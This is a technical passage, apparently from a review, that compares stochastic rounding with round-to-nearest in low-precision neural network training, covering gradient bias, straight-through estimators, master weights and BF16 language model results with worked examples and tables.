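*MuonQ* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about noise, from a test on a language model. The test stored the state of the Muon optimizer in 4 bits and compared the two rounding modes on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. Validation perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 40.93 with round-to-nearest and 42.99 with stochastic rounding, against 36.36 for Muon with full-precision momentum. The gap to full precision was thus 45% larger with stochastic rounding than with round-to-nearest, and stochastic rounding also made the training loss more erratic.

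The experiment rounded only the momentum matrix, which Muon carries from one step to the next, to 4 bits, and not the weights or gradients. MuonQ scales this matrix to length 1 and splits it into U·S + R, where U and S hold the strongest one-sixteenth of its directions and R holds the remainder. MuonQ then passes the entries of all three through a logarithmic curve that gives small values more of the rounding levels, and rounds them to 4-bit integers. Each weight update uses that step's momentum from before rounding, so the rounding error first affects the weights one step later.

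Su and co-authors attribute the result to how Muon uses its momentum. Because Muon discards the singular values, an error that only rescales the momentum disappears, but one that rotates it remains in full. They argue that random rounding keeps adding such rotations, and that these do not cancel over time, whereas they would in an optimizer that treats each entry separately.

This is evidence that noise can do more harm than round-to-nearest's bias, but it isn't a clean test of unbiased rounding. Stochastic rounding is unbiased here only on the logarithmic scale, and converting back to the original scale is nonlinear. In a group whose largest entry is 1, the two highest grid values are 0.45 and 1. An entry of 0.67 lies halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, so stochastic rounding picks each half the time and returns 0.73 on average. The method therefore had extra noise and a bias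 of up to several per cent. The comparison also covers only one small model.

### When bias matters more than noise

Fitzgibbon and Felix disagree in a brief response to the 2020 paper on trading bias against variance. They suggest that bias matters more in large-scale machine learning because one training iteration involves millions or billions of roundings. As in long sums, the total of N errors grows like N if they share a bias, but only like √N if they are independent and unbiased.

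The relevant N, though, is the number of errors that accumulate in the same quantity, such as one weight over many steps or one entry of a matrix product, not the total number of roundings. A billion roundings spread over a billion weights put one error into each weight, and for a single error round-to-nearest is more accurate.

Stochastic rounding is more accurate than round-to-nearest on a long sum only if the round-to-nearest errors tend to share a direction. If the inputs are spread evenly across the gaps between representable numbers and vary independently, the round-to-nearest errors also average zero. With a gap of Δ, the typical total error after N terms is Δ√(N/12) for round-to-nearest and Δ√(N/6) for stochastic rounding, which is about 1.4 times larger for any N. This fits Connolly and colleagues' finding that round-to-nearest was slightly more accurate on sums of random numbers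 with mixed signs.

Fitzgibbon and Felix's argument holds when the inputs stay in the same part of the gap. A weight that should move by 0.01Δ in the same direction at every step never moves under round-to-nearest. The accumulated error exceeds the typical noise of stochastic rounding after 99 steps, and after 10,000 steps it is 100Δ, compared with about 10Δ of noise. Their experiments fit this case because they round stored weights after every update.

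The noise must also cancel, which requires independent random draws and an operation that sums the rounded values. Muon's treatment of its momentum does not meet the second requirement, and neither do the nonlinear functions in the forward pass. Noise in the forward pass can cause separate harm, and Chmiel and colleagues round to nearest there. Even in sums that meet both requirements, some other unbiased methods add less noise than stochastic rounding.

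## Whether unbiased rounding gives an unbiased gradient

A convergence proof needs the gradient that the optimizer applies to equal ∇F(w) on average, so that the error term vanishes from the one-step inequality. Stochastic rounding meets this condition when it is applied to a gradient that has already been computed. But low-precision training also rounds the weights and activations used to compute the gradient, and unbiased rounding of those usually produces a biased gradient. Most current theory therefore proves that the applied gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the network with rounded weights and activations, rather than ∇F(w).

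### Rounding the weights

Suppose a network has one weight w and the loss w⁴/4, so its gradient is w³. At w = 0.5 the gradient is 0.125. If the only grid values are 0 and 1, stochastic rounding picks each half the time, so the gradient at the rounded weight is 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, four times the true value. The rounding is unbiased, since the rounded weight averages 0.5, but the gradient is biased because w³ is not linear in w.

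For a general gradient function g, expand g around w:

g(Q(w)) ≈ g(w) + g′(w)(Q(w) − w) + ½g″(w)(Q(w) − w)²

Unbiased rounding makes the middle term average zero. The last term averages half the second derivative of the gradient times the rounding variance, so

bias ≈ ½g″(w)·q(1 − q)Δ²

In the example, g″ = 6w = 3 and the variance is 0.25, so the bias is 0.375, exactly the gap between 0.125 and 0.5. If a network rounds many weights with independent draws, each weight adds a term of this kind.

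Round-to-nearest keeps the middle term, which is proportional to Δ and not to Δ². Stochastic rounding therefore has the smaller bias on a fine grid, but it can have the larger one on a coarse grid. For the gradient w³:

| Grid | Weight | True gradient | Gradient after round-to-nearest | Average gradient after stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tenths | 0.54 | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.161 |

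Quadratic losses avoid this problem because their gradient is linear, so g″ is zero and the average gradient is correct for any Δ. *SWALP* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used this property to train without master weights. It rounds the weights stochastically at every step and keeps a high-precision average of the rounded weights, which training never uses. On quadratic losses, this average provably converges to the exact minimum however coarse the grid is. On other strongly convex losses, the paper's bound leaves a squared error proportional to M², where M limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change and is zero only for quadratics. Success on linear regression is therefore weak evidence that a rounding method will work on a neural network.

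### Rounding the activations

Unbiased rounding in the forward pass can also produce biased outputs, because activation functions and losses are nonlinear. Suppose an activation of 0.3 enters a neuron that outputs max(0, a − 0.5). The exact output is 0. Stochastic rounding to whole numbers rounds the activation up to 1 with probability 0.3, in which case the neuron outputs 0.5. Otherwise the activation rounds to 0 and the neuron outputs 0, so the average output is 0.15.

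*Logarithmic Unbiased Quantization* (Chmiel, Banner and colleagues, 2021) concludes from this that stochastic rounding should not be used in the forward pass, because it adds squared error without removing the bias. This is too strong as a general argument, since stochastic rounding does remove the part of the bias proportional to Δ, which is most of the bias on a fine grid. But the paper's experiment supports the conclusion at 4 bits, where the grid is coarse. In ResNet-18 training on CIFAR-100 with only one pass quantized to 4 bits at a time, round-to-nearest did better for the forward pass and stochastic rounding did better for the backward pass.

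### Products and squares

The gradient for a weight is a sum of products, each an activation times an incoming gradient. If the computer rounds both factors with independent draws, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[Q(a)Q(b)] = ab

Unbiased rounding to whole numbers rounds 0.3 up to 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.6 up to 1 with probability 0.6. The product of the rounded numbers is 1 only when both round up, and otherwise it is 0. If the two roundings are independent, both round up with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the average product equals the exact product. If one random threshold decides both roundings, both numbers round up whenever the threshold is below 0.3, and the average product is 0.3.

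If a and b are rounded independently, with variances σ_a² and σ_b², the variance of their product is a²σ_b² + b²σ_a² + σ_a²σ_b². Liu and colleagues use this expression to bound the noise in each entry of the weight gradient. For 0.3 and 0.6 the variance is 0.148, so the typical error is about twice the product.

A weight can also end up multiplied by itself. Take a network with two weights, output y = w₂w₁ and loss y²/2. The gradient for w₁ is w₂²w₁, because the forward pass multiplies by w₂ and the backward pass multiplies by it again. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the true gradient is 0.25. If the computer rounds w₂ once to 0 or 1 and uses the result in both passes, the average gradient is 0.5. If each pass rounds w₂ separately, the average is 0.25. Rounding separately removes the bias here only because this network has no activation function.

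Adam keeps a running average v of squared gradients, and the earlier sections showed that rounding adds its variance to that average. For a steady gradient g between 0 and Δ, the exact square is g² and the variance is g(Δ − g), so v settles near gΔ. Adam divides by √v, so a weight that should move by α at each step still moves in the right direction, but only by about α√(g/Δ). That is 55% of the correct distance at g = 0.3Δ and 10% at g = 0.01Δ.

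Batch noise makes this less serious in practice, because v already contains the variance of the batch gradients. If that variance is 100 times the rounding variance, the rounding shortens the step by at most about 0.5%. The issue does not affect the bounds for Adam from Ozkara and colleagues, because they cover only the rounding of updated weights.

### Changing the target

The usual fix is to compare the computed gradient with that of a network whose forward pass is already rounded, instead of the unrounded network. *A Statistical Framework for Low-bitwidth Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach. It compares quantization-aware training, which rounds weights and activations in the forward pass but computes the gradient in full precision, with fully quantized training, which also rounds the gradients that pass from layer to layer. The paper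 proves that, for any given batch, the fully quantized gradient has an expected value exactly equal to the quantization-aware gradient. The nonlinear effects of rounding in the forward pass no longer count as an error, because both methods train the same rounded network.

The proof works backwards from the last layer. Let δ_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, and let G_l be the gradient for that layer's weights. Without rounding, the backward pass computes

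δ_{l−1} = δ_l J_l and G_l = δ_l K_l

The forward pass determines both matrices. J_l contains the layer's rounded weights and the slopes of its activation function, and K_l contains the rounded activations that entered the layer. The low-precision backward pass rounds the incoming gradient before using it:

δ̂_{l−1} = Q(δ̂_l)J_l and Ĝ_l = Q(δ̂_l)K_l

At the last layer, δ̂ and δ are equal because the computer has not yet rounded any gradient. Suppose that δ̂_l has mean δ_l at some layer l. Because rounding is unbiased, Q(δ̂_l) has mean δ̂_l when δ̂_l is held fixed, so its mean over all the random draws is δ_l. Multiplying Q(δ̂_l) by J_l or K_l multiplies its mean by the same matrix, because neither matrix depends on the draws in the backward pass. So δ̂_{l−1} has mean δ_{l−1} and Ĝ_l has mean G_l, and the same argument applies to the next layer down.

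This depends on the backward pass being linear in the gradient it receives, even though the network is not linear in its inputs. With the activation function max(0, z), for example, the forward pass determines whether each neuron's slope is 0 or 1, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by that fixed slope.

Suppose a layer with a rounded weight of 0.5 receives a gradient of 0.4, so the exact gradient for the layer below is 0.2. Stochastic rounding to whole numbers turns 0.4 into 1 with probability 0.4 and into 0 otherwise, so the layer below receives either 0.5 or 0. That layer rounds again, and 0.5 becomes 1 half the time. The result is 1 with probability 0.2, so the average is still 0.2 after two roundings. Round-to-nearest would have turned 0.4 into 0, and the layer below would always have received 0.

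Chen and colleagues assumed a deterministic forward pass, which rules out both stochastic rounding in that pass and dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons. The argument still holds for a random forward pass if the target is the gradient of the particular rounded network the computer ran, which is how Wang and colleagues state it.

The current form of the result, from Liu and colleagues, allows more rounding in the backward pass. Their method rounds the weights once per batch and uses the same rounded copy in both passes. It keeps the activations in high precision during the forward pass. For the backward pass, it stochastically rounds the activations and the incoming gradients with separate random draws, so each weight gradient is a sum of products of independently rounded factors. Its average over those draws is the network's gradient at the rounded weights.

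Current 4-bit recipes are similar. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies stochastic rounding only to the incoming gradient in the two backward multiplications, and rounds weights, activations and scale factors to nearest. According to the same paper, Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for low-precision training, also applies stochastic rounding to that gradient.

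Block scaling can break the requirement that both passes use the same rounded weights. The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so a weight may share its scale factor with different neighbours in each pass. For example, if a weight of 0.3 is in a forward block whose largest entry is 6, the scale is 1 and FP4 rounds the weight to 0.5. If the largest entry in its backward block is 3, the scale is 0.5 and the weight becomes 0.25. The backward pass then doesn't compute the gradient of the network used in the forward pass.

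Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, avoid this with square blocks, which contain the same entries after transposition. They describe the mismatch as a fundamental source of instability, but the effect seems milder in their runs. On a language model with a billion parameters, every method with block scaling trained stably. Square blocks ended with a loss about 1.1% above that of BF16 training, and the competing schemes ended around 2% above it.

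### The straight-through estimator

The gradient in Chen and colleagues' theorem is not an ordinary derivative. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Exact differentiation would give every master weight a gradient of zero.

The straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio, Nicholas Léonard and Aaron Courville proposed in 2013, runs the staircase in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. If the computer rounds only the weights, this gives the usual master-weight update:

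w ← w − α∇F(Q(w))

For numbers outside the format's range, the usual version sets the gradient to zero, as *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes.

Stochastic rounding partly justifies the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope of rounding as 1. Within the range of the format, stochastic rounding returns the input x on average, so the slope of its average output is 1. *JacQuant* (2026) uses this idea to build a reference gradient, adding uniform noise before rounding and differentiating the average result. Compared with this reference, the plain estimator is biased near the clipping limits, where the average flattens out but the estimator still passes on the full gradient.

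However, the slope of the average rounded value is not the slope of the average loss. With the loss w⁴/4 again and grid values 0 and 1, the rounded network has a loss of ¼ with probability w and 0 otherwise, so its average loss is w/4, with a slope of 0.25. At w = 0.5 the straight-through gradient averages 0.5, so it is a biased estimate of both this slope and the gradient of the unrounded network, which is 0.125.

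With round-to-nearest, the bias can stop the weights from settling. Suppose the loss is (w − 0.3)²/2 and the gradient is computed after rounding w to a whole number. A master weight of 0 rounds to 0, where the gradient is −0.3, so the master weight rises. At 0.5 it starts rounding to 1, where the gradient is 0.7, and the next step pushes it back down. At any small learning rate, the master weight hovers around 0.5, and the rounded weight is 0 in about 70% of steps and 1 in the other 30%. The rounded weight averages 0.3, the true minimum, but a finished low-precision model has to use 0 or 1. Its loss is 0.045 or 0.245, depending on when training stops.

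Li (2026), in *Q-MINO*, attributes such oscillations to the mismatch between the straight-through gradient and the quantized loss, and reports that they are worst in very short number formats. Li proposes an optimizer that combines several recent gradients into one steadier direction, and proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of a solution.

### Theory of the straight-through bias

The same bias can be useful. Suppose the loss is zero for weights between −0.6 and 0.6 and equals 5(|w| − 0.6)² outside that interval. A master weight of 0.55 is at a minimum, so ordinary training would leave it there. Rounded to a whole number, it becomes 1, where the loss is 0.8 and the straight-through gradient is 4, which pushes the master weight down. Once the master weight is below 0.5, it rounds to 0, where both the loss and the gradient are zero, and training stops.

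Li, Ma and Cui (2026) proved a many-dimensional version in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*. They model the loss near a trained network as a flat-bottomed valley with steep walls. If rounding puts the weights on a wall, the straight-through gradient points partly back towards the valley floor, and the rounded weights reach the floor in a number of steps proportional to 1/α. In the simplest case, the theorem requires the rounding error to be less than half the radius of the floor, and smaller still if the walls are shallow. It covers only weight rounding and doesn't guarantee that the rounded weights stay on the floor after reaching it.

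Their experiments fit this account. They rounded the weights of several image classifiers to 2 bits, and quantization-aware training recovered accuracy that the same amount of extra full-precision training followed by rounding did not. A test on a 213-million-parameter language model in FP4 gave a similar result, but it was a single run.

Results on activations concern much smaller networks. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, notes that the straight-through gradient is generally neither a gradient nor a subgradient (a generalized slope for functions with corners) of the network's loss. But it is an exact subgradient of a different, convex loss in the special case of a two-layer network with neurons that output 0 or 1, fixed output weights, and trainable weights that start at zero. Every neuron then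 learns the same direction up to sign, so the whole network behaves like a linear classifier. The straight-through method becomes the perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights after each mistake. Ying points out that this reduction is not new, and uses it to bound how well the trained classifier does on unseen data.

The earlier results in Ying's review also apply only in restricted settings. Penghang Yin and colleagues showed that, with normally distributed inputs and a suitable surrogate slope, the average straight-through gradient correlates positively with the gradient of the expected loss, so descending along it reduces that loss. They also found that the identity version can be unstable near some minima. Yu Bai, Yu-Xiang Wang and Edo Liberty constructed a convex problem on which straight-through training with binary weights never converges.

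In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) proved that a two-layer network with binary weights and activations reaches the global minimum given enough training samples. In their experiments, the method failed on data that did not follow a normal distribution, but it worked after they normalized the data.

### What a theorem about the changed target guarantees

Unbiasedness for the quantization-aware gradient applies to a single step. At the same weights and on the same batch, rounding the backward pass adds variance to the update but does not change its average. Chen and colleagues argue informally that training with and without this rounding therefore follows the same path as the learning rate goes to zero. *1-Bit FQT* (2024) says the result ensures that both "converge to the same point in expectation", but the theorem does not show this. Once the noise has moved the two runs' weights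 apart, they compute gradients at different weights.

The extra variance can also make training fail. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 77.09% accuracy in full precision and 77.35% with 8-bit quantization-aware training, so changing the target did not reduce accuracy. But when Chen and colleagues also rounded the gradients to 4 bits with one scale for the whole tensor, training diverged, although the gradient was still unbiased.

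The theorem also does not show that quantization-aware training converges. The standard proof shows that the average gradient approaches zero, which requires a point where the gradient is zero. In the example with the minimum at 0.3, the straight-through gradient is always −0.3 or 0.7, so it is never zero.

Liu and colleagues get around this by returning to the gradient of the unrounded network at the master weights w_t. They treat the difference between the two gradients as a bias of at most B_W:

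average of E‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 4(F(w₀) − F_min)/(αT) + 2αL(σ² + σ_Q²)/b + (2 + 4αL)B_W²

As before, b is the batch size and σ_Q² is the rounding noise for one sample. B_W is ½L√d·Δ for round-to-nearest weights, where Δ is the gap between adjacent weight values and d is the number of weights. B_W is twice as large for stochastically rounded weights, but it is a worst-case bound, and the bound on the average squared error is the same for both methods.

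The bound thus applies to the high-precision master weights, but a user runs the model with the rounded weights, in 4 or 8 bits. In the whole-number example, the master weight ends near 0.5, where the squared gradient is 0.04, well below the floor of at least 0.5. The bound holds, but the rounded model has the worse of its two possible losses 30% of the time. Only a finer weight grid can bring the floor below 2B_W².

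## Rounding the stored weights

Stochastic rounding can only partly replace high-precision master weights. It prevents stagnation because small updates take effect on average, but it also adds weight noise that a smaller learning rate does not remove. In a 16-bit format, this noise is small enough for language models to match mixed-precision training, but it seriously harms training in formats with very few values.

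### The error floor

Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, analysed gradient descent that stores nothing but rounded weights:

w ← SR(w − αg)

The old weight already lies on the grid, so all of the rounding error comes from the update αg. As in the proof for QSGD, the rounding variance of each entry is at most Δ times the size of the number being rounded, which here is α|gᵢ|. Adding up the d entries gives

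E‖r‖² ≤ αΔ·(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) ≤ √d·Δ·α·‖g‖

where r is the vector of rounding errors. If G² limits the average of ‖g‖², the expected squared error per step is at most √d·Δ·α·G.

When the stored weights are rounded, the variance of the rounding error is proportional to the learning rate α. At a tenth of the learning rate, a weight jumps a tenth as often, but each jump is still a full grid step Δ. When an optimizer instead rounds the gradient and keeps master weights, the rounding error reaches the weights multiplied by α, so its variance is proportional to α².

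For convex losses, Li and colleagues tracked the squared distance from the minimum w*. Unbiasedness removes the product of r and w − w*, which leaves

E‖w′ − w*‖² ≤ ‖w − w*‖² − 2α(F(w) − F(w*)) + α²G² + √d·Δ·α·G

Progress and rounding noise are now both proportional to α. Dividing by 2α and averaging over many steps leaves a batch-noise term of αG²/2, which disappears as α shrinks, and a rounding term of √d·Δ·G/2, which does not depend on α. The loss therefore has a floor that only a finer grid can lower. The same steps in the non-convex proof give a floor of L√d·Δ·G for the average squared gradient.

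The floor in Li and colleagues' theorem is not always a real limit. They call it unavoidable because the weights have to stay on the grid, but the theorem bounds the loss at the average of all the weights visited during training, which need not lie on the grid. On quadratic losses, the averaging method SWALP reaches the exact minimum with weights rounded in this way.

### Accumulating updates in high precision

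Li and colleagues compared stochastic rounding with BinaryConnect, a 2015 method that keeps master weights and computes gradients at a copy with only two possible values per weight. For general convex losses, their bound for BinaryConnect also has a floor proportional to Δ. For strongly convex losses, the floor is proportional to L₂, a limit on how fast the second derivatives of the loss change, so it vanishes when the loss is quadratic. Li and colleagues therefore expected BinaryConnect to do much better wherever the loss is nearly quadratic over distances of about Δ.

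Li and colleagues state this result for both rounding rules, but the proof requires weight-rounding errors that average to zero, so it covers only stochastic rounding of the master weights. Round-to-nearest can fail even on a quadratic, as in the earlier example where the master weight settled near 0.5 instead of 0.3. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rounded copy of the master weights, which they acknowledge makes the bounds for the two methods hard to compare.

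### Why a smaller learning rate does not help

A one-weight example shows the difference between the methods. The loss is w²/2, the weight must be a whole number, and the batch gradient is w + 1 or w − 1 with equal probability. At w = 0, the update is α or −α, and stochastic rounding turns it into a step of size 1 with probability α. The weight therefore moves to 1 or −1 with probability α/2 each. At w = 1, the gradient is 2 or 0, so the weight returns to 0 with probability α.

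In the long run, the weight spends half its time at the minimum and a quarter at each of 1 and −1. These fractions don't depend on the learning rate α, because every jump probability is proportional to it. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 only makes the weight jump a tenth as often.

Between −0.5 and 0.5, the master weight drifts at random in steps of α while its rounded copy stays at 0. If the master weight leaves this interval, the gradient pushes it back. With round-to-nearest, the rounded copy is away from the minimum for a fraction α of steps, which is 10% at α = 0.1 and 1% at α = 0.01.

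This advantage depends on the minimum being close to a grid value. If the minimum is at 0.3 and the gradients are exact, both methods give a rounded weight of 0 in 70% of steps and 1 in the rest, at any small learning rate.

Li and colleagues proved the general version by treating stochastic rounding as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. For small α, the probability that a weight moves up by one gap is α/Δ times the average size of the negative part of its batch gradient. The probability that it moves down is the same formula with the positive part. Halving α halves these probabilities, so the long-run share of time spent at each grid point doesn't change.

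They prove that this long-run distribution approaches a fixed limit as α goes to zero, and that the limit gives every grid point a positive probability. The theorem assumes that very large gradients are rare and that each entry of the batch gradient can have either sign at every point. They also prove that the time the chain needs to reach its long-run distribution grows without bound as α shrinks. The distribution still favours low losses, since downhill moves are more likely than uphill ones. But decaying the learning rate, which normally lets training settle into a minimum, no longer concentrates the distribution further.

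They demonstrated this on a one-variable loss with three valleys, using a gap of 0.5 and a million steps per run. As the learning rate fell from 1 to 0.001, BinaryConnect's weights concentrated on one minimum. With stochastic rounding, the weights concentrated slightly at first but remained spread out.

The theory suggests using larger batches instead. A larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average, so fewer jumps go uphill. In the whole-number example, a batch four times as large raises the share of time spent at the minimum from 50% to 73%, and one sixteen times as large raises it to 84%.

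### Binary weights

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on image classifiers trained with Adam. The weights in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, had only two possible values. The table gives test error in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.10 | 33.98 | 36.04 |
| BinaryConnect | 8.83 | 35.34 | 52.11 |
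| Stochastic rounding, large batches | 19.84 | 50.79 | 77.68 |
| Stochastic rounding | 26.49 | 58.06 | 88.86 |
| Round-to-nearest | 33.56 | 68.39 | 91.07 |

Unbiased stochastic rounding beat round-to-nearest in every column, but it performed far worse than the method with master weights. Li and colleagues also tried batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 on ResNet-56 with CIFAR-10. Stochastic rounding improved with each increase, closing about a third of its gap to full precision overall, whereas BinaryConnect did best with small batches.

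The number of weights that changed in another CIFAR-10 network fit the theory. Round-to-nearest changed no convolutional weights, so only the other layers learned. With stochastic rounding, nearly 40% of the weights eventually differed from their starting values, close to the 50% that random reassignment would produce. BinaryConnect never changed more than 20%.

Binary weights are an extreme case in which stochastic rounding is biased. Every stored weight is at one end of the range, so clipping cancels any update that points outwards. A single jump to the other stored value also reverses the weight's sign, whereas a jump to the next BF16 value changes a weight by less than 1%.

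### Embedding tables

Floating-point gaps shrink with the weight, which changes the error floor, as Zhang, Yang and Yuen (2018), in *Training with Low-precision Embedding Tables*, showed for strongly convex losses. If the gap is at most ε times the size of the weight, the rounding variance depends on ε‖w‖ instead of √d·Δ. The floor then includes the term

½·ε·G·‖w*‖

with ε = 2⁻¹⁰ for FP16. Zeros and very small weights therefore add little to the floor, however many of them there are.

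The bound is still far too loose to predict results for large models. BF16 has ε = 2⁻⁷. If a model has a billion weights of size 0.01 and gradients of length 1, ‖w*‖ is 316 and the floor is about 1.2. That is about half the total loss that BF16 language models reach in practice.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on recommender systems, where most of the memory goes to embedding tables, which store a row of numbers for each user, product or other category. The researchers updated each entry in FP32 and stored it in FP16. The models predicted clicks on adverts from a public data set of more than 4 billion records, and the table gives their log loss, for which lower is better.

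| Numbers per row | FP32 | FP16, stochastic | FP16, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12704 | 0.12702 | 0.12769 |
| 16 | 0.12661 | 0.12662 | 0.12715 |
| 32 | 0.12625 | 0.12629 | 0.12674 |
| 64 | 0.12603 | 0.12606 | 0.12651 |

Stochastic rounding came within 0.00004 of FP32 at every size and used about half the memory. Round-to-nearest lost around 0.0005 or more, which is more than FP32 lost when the row length was halved. Stochastic rounding also halved the memory of a production model at Facebook with billions of parameters without reducing its quality.

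Zhang and colleagues saw the bias directly by replaying one entry's updates in FP16 and FP32. The entry was positive and received about twice as many negative updates as positive ones. With round-to-nearest, the FP16 value ended up above the FP32 value because many small negative updates were rounded away. Such losses are common with Adagrad, the optimizer they used, because its steps generally shrink during training.

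### Language models in BF16

Early attempts to train language models this way did worse than mixed precision. According to Ozkara and colleagues, Pedram Zamirai and colleagues got 7% worse perplexity on BERT-base, a small language model, and Jack Rae and colleagues got 2% worse validation loss on a model with 420 million parameters. Both teams used stochastic rounding for the weight update and the same training settings as in their mixed-precision runs.

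Ozkara and colleagues argue that stochastic rounding needs a higher learning rate. In one example, a weight receives two updates, each half the gap between grid values, followed by tiny updates of a fraction ε of the gap. In exact arithmetic, the weight reaches the next grid value after two steps. With stochastic rounding, it gets there within two steps with probability 3/4. Otherwise it takes an average of 1/ε further steps, which can be longer than the rest of training if the learning rate is decaying.

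They also simulated Adam on a linear loss with a decaying learning rate. FP32 weights reached the minimum in 4,600 steps. BF16 weights with stochastic rounding took 7,700 steps on average, and 40,000 in one run. Raising the lowest learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 reduced the BF16 average to about 4,600.

They then trained five models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, tuning the peak learning rate for each method. The mixed-precision baseline kept its weights in FP32. The other two methods kept every array in BF16 and differed only in how they rounded the weight update.

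| Parameters | Mixed precision, perplexity | BF16 stochastic, perplexity | BF16 nearest, perplexity | Learning rate, mixed precision | Learning rate, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.45 | 14.07 | 16.38 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| 770 million | 12.83 | 12.63 | 15.28 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.48 | 10.46 | 11.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.31 | 10.22 | 11.67 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
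| 6.7 billion | 10.11 | 10.05 | 11.64 | 0.00036 | 0.00055 |

Stochastic rounding removed the penalty for storing weights in BF16, which was 13% to 19% with round-to-nearest. Its lead over mixed precision is less certain. The lead nearly vanished at 1.3 billion parameters, the one size at which both methods used the same learning rate, so it seems to come from the higher learning rates used with stochastic rounding at other sizes. Mixed precision failed to converge at three of the learning rates chosen for stochastic rounding. For the largest model, though, the search covered only three learning rates, and mixed precision might have done better at one between 0.00036 and 0.00055.

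Ozkara and colleagues conjecture that rounding noise makes high learning rates safer. Earlier work had linked instability in Adam to gradients that stay correlated from step to step, and independent noise reduces this correlation. Their calculation adds random noise to a simulated gradient, which illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

Memory use fell by 11% to 30%. Training ran up to 1.54 times as fast as with the most accurate mixed-precision setup, but only 3% to 6% faster than with one that already does almost everything in BF16.

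*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compared FP32 weights with BF16 weights under both rounding rules, using small batches, where individual updates are noisy and many of them have to accumulate. With stochastic rounding, BF16 weights came close to FP32 even at the smallest batch sizes. The binary experiments therefore seem to need large batches because of the coarse grid, not because of stochastic rounding itself.

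### A penalty on gradients

Ozkara and colleagues also suggest that stochastic rounding improves the solution by changing the loss that training minimizes. For gradient descent with full-data gradients, they derived the modified loss

F_SR(w) = F(w) + (α/4)‖∇F(w)‖² + (α/4)E‖ξ‖²

where ξ is the rounding error of the new weight divided by α. The middle term is a known effect of taking finite steps instead of following the slope continuously. When an update is smaller than the gap, the average of ξᵢ² is Δᵢ|∇F(w)ᵢ|/α − ∇F(w)ᵢ². The terms that contain α then cancel, and the modified loss becomes

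F(w) + ¼·(Δ₁|∇F(w)₁| + … + Δ_d|∇F(w)_d|)

The penalty favours regions where gradients are small, and a lower learning rate does not weaken it. Ozkara and colleagues interpret the penalty as an implicit form of quantization-aware training. They warn that it can dominate the loss and make training stagnate when the gap Δ is large.

However, the formula does not describe the average path of the weights in general. With the loss w²/2, stochastic rounding gives an average update of exactly −αw, so the average weight follows ordinary gradient descent. The penalty would add a constant pull of Δ/4 towards zero, but no such pull occurs. The variance of the rounding error is still proportional to the size of the update, so weights fluctuate less where gradients are small.

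### Two bounds for Adam

Ozkara and colleagues proved convergence bounds for Adam with each rounding rule. They assume a smooth loss with a lower limit, batch gradients whose entries never exceed R in size, and no momentum. Only the updated weights are in low precision. For stochastic rounding, the part of the bound that does not fade with training time is

2Rd·(2R/√(1 − β₂) + αL/(1 − β₂))·ln(1/β₂) + RdΔL·√(ln(1/β₂)/(1 − β₂))

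Here Δ is the largest gap around any weight, and β₂ is Adam's decay factor for squared gradients. The logarithm is close to 1 − β₂ when β₂ is near 1, so the expression is roughly

4R²d√(1 − β₂) + 2RdαL + RdΔL

The first two terms are Adam's error in exact arithmetic, and the last comes from rounding. Rounding contributes little if Δ is well below the learning rate α, which is the theoretical case for raising α. At the learning rates in the table above, a BF16 weight of 0.01 meets this condition because its gap is 0.00006, but a weight of 1 does not because its gap is 0.0078.

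For round-to-nearest, the published bound doubles the rounding term and adds the term proportional to 1/α described earlier. The doubling arises only because the proof allows each error to be as large as a full gap, when it is at most half a gap. With the half-gap limit, the rounding term is the same as for stochastic rounding.

The extra term from the bias remains. The proof's steps give it a prefactor of 2R, not the published √(1 − β₂). With both corrections, the largest part of the extra term is dR²Δ/α. The assumptions already limit the squared gradient to at most dR², so the guarantee for round-to-nearest gives no information once the gap Δ is as large as the learning rate α.

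The guarantee for stochastic rounding is also weak in practice. Ozkara and colleagues trained with β₂ = 0.95, which makes the first of Adam's own error terms in the bound 0.92·dR², even without rounding error.

Both results are upper bounds, so they cannot prove that one method is better. Proving that stochastic rounding is better would require a lower bound on the error of round-to-nearest, and no such bound could hold from every starting point. In the example with loss w²/2, gradient noise of ±1 and α = 0.01, a weight that starts at the minimum, 0, stays there under round-to-nearest, while stochastic rounding moves it away half the time. If the weight starts at 5, round-to-nearest leaves it there forever, and stochastic rounding brings it down.

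### When lost updates do no harm

Language-model experiments show the same dependence on the starting point. Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, continued training Pythia-410M from a late checkpoint, rounding the weight matrices to E4M3 after every update and keeping no master copy. Gradients and optimizer states stayed in higher precision.

| Weights | Validation loss after 256 updates |
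|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.4337 |
| Round-to-nearest | 2.4207 to 2.4219 |
| FP32 | 2.4266 to 2.4272 |
| Stochastic rounding | 2.4471 to 2.4497 |

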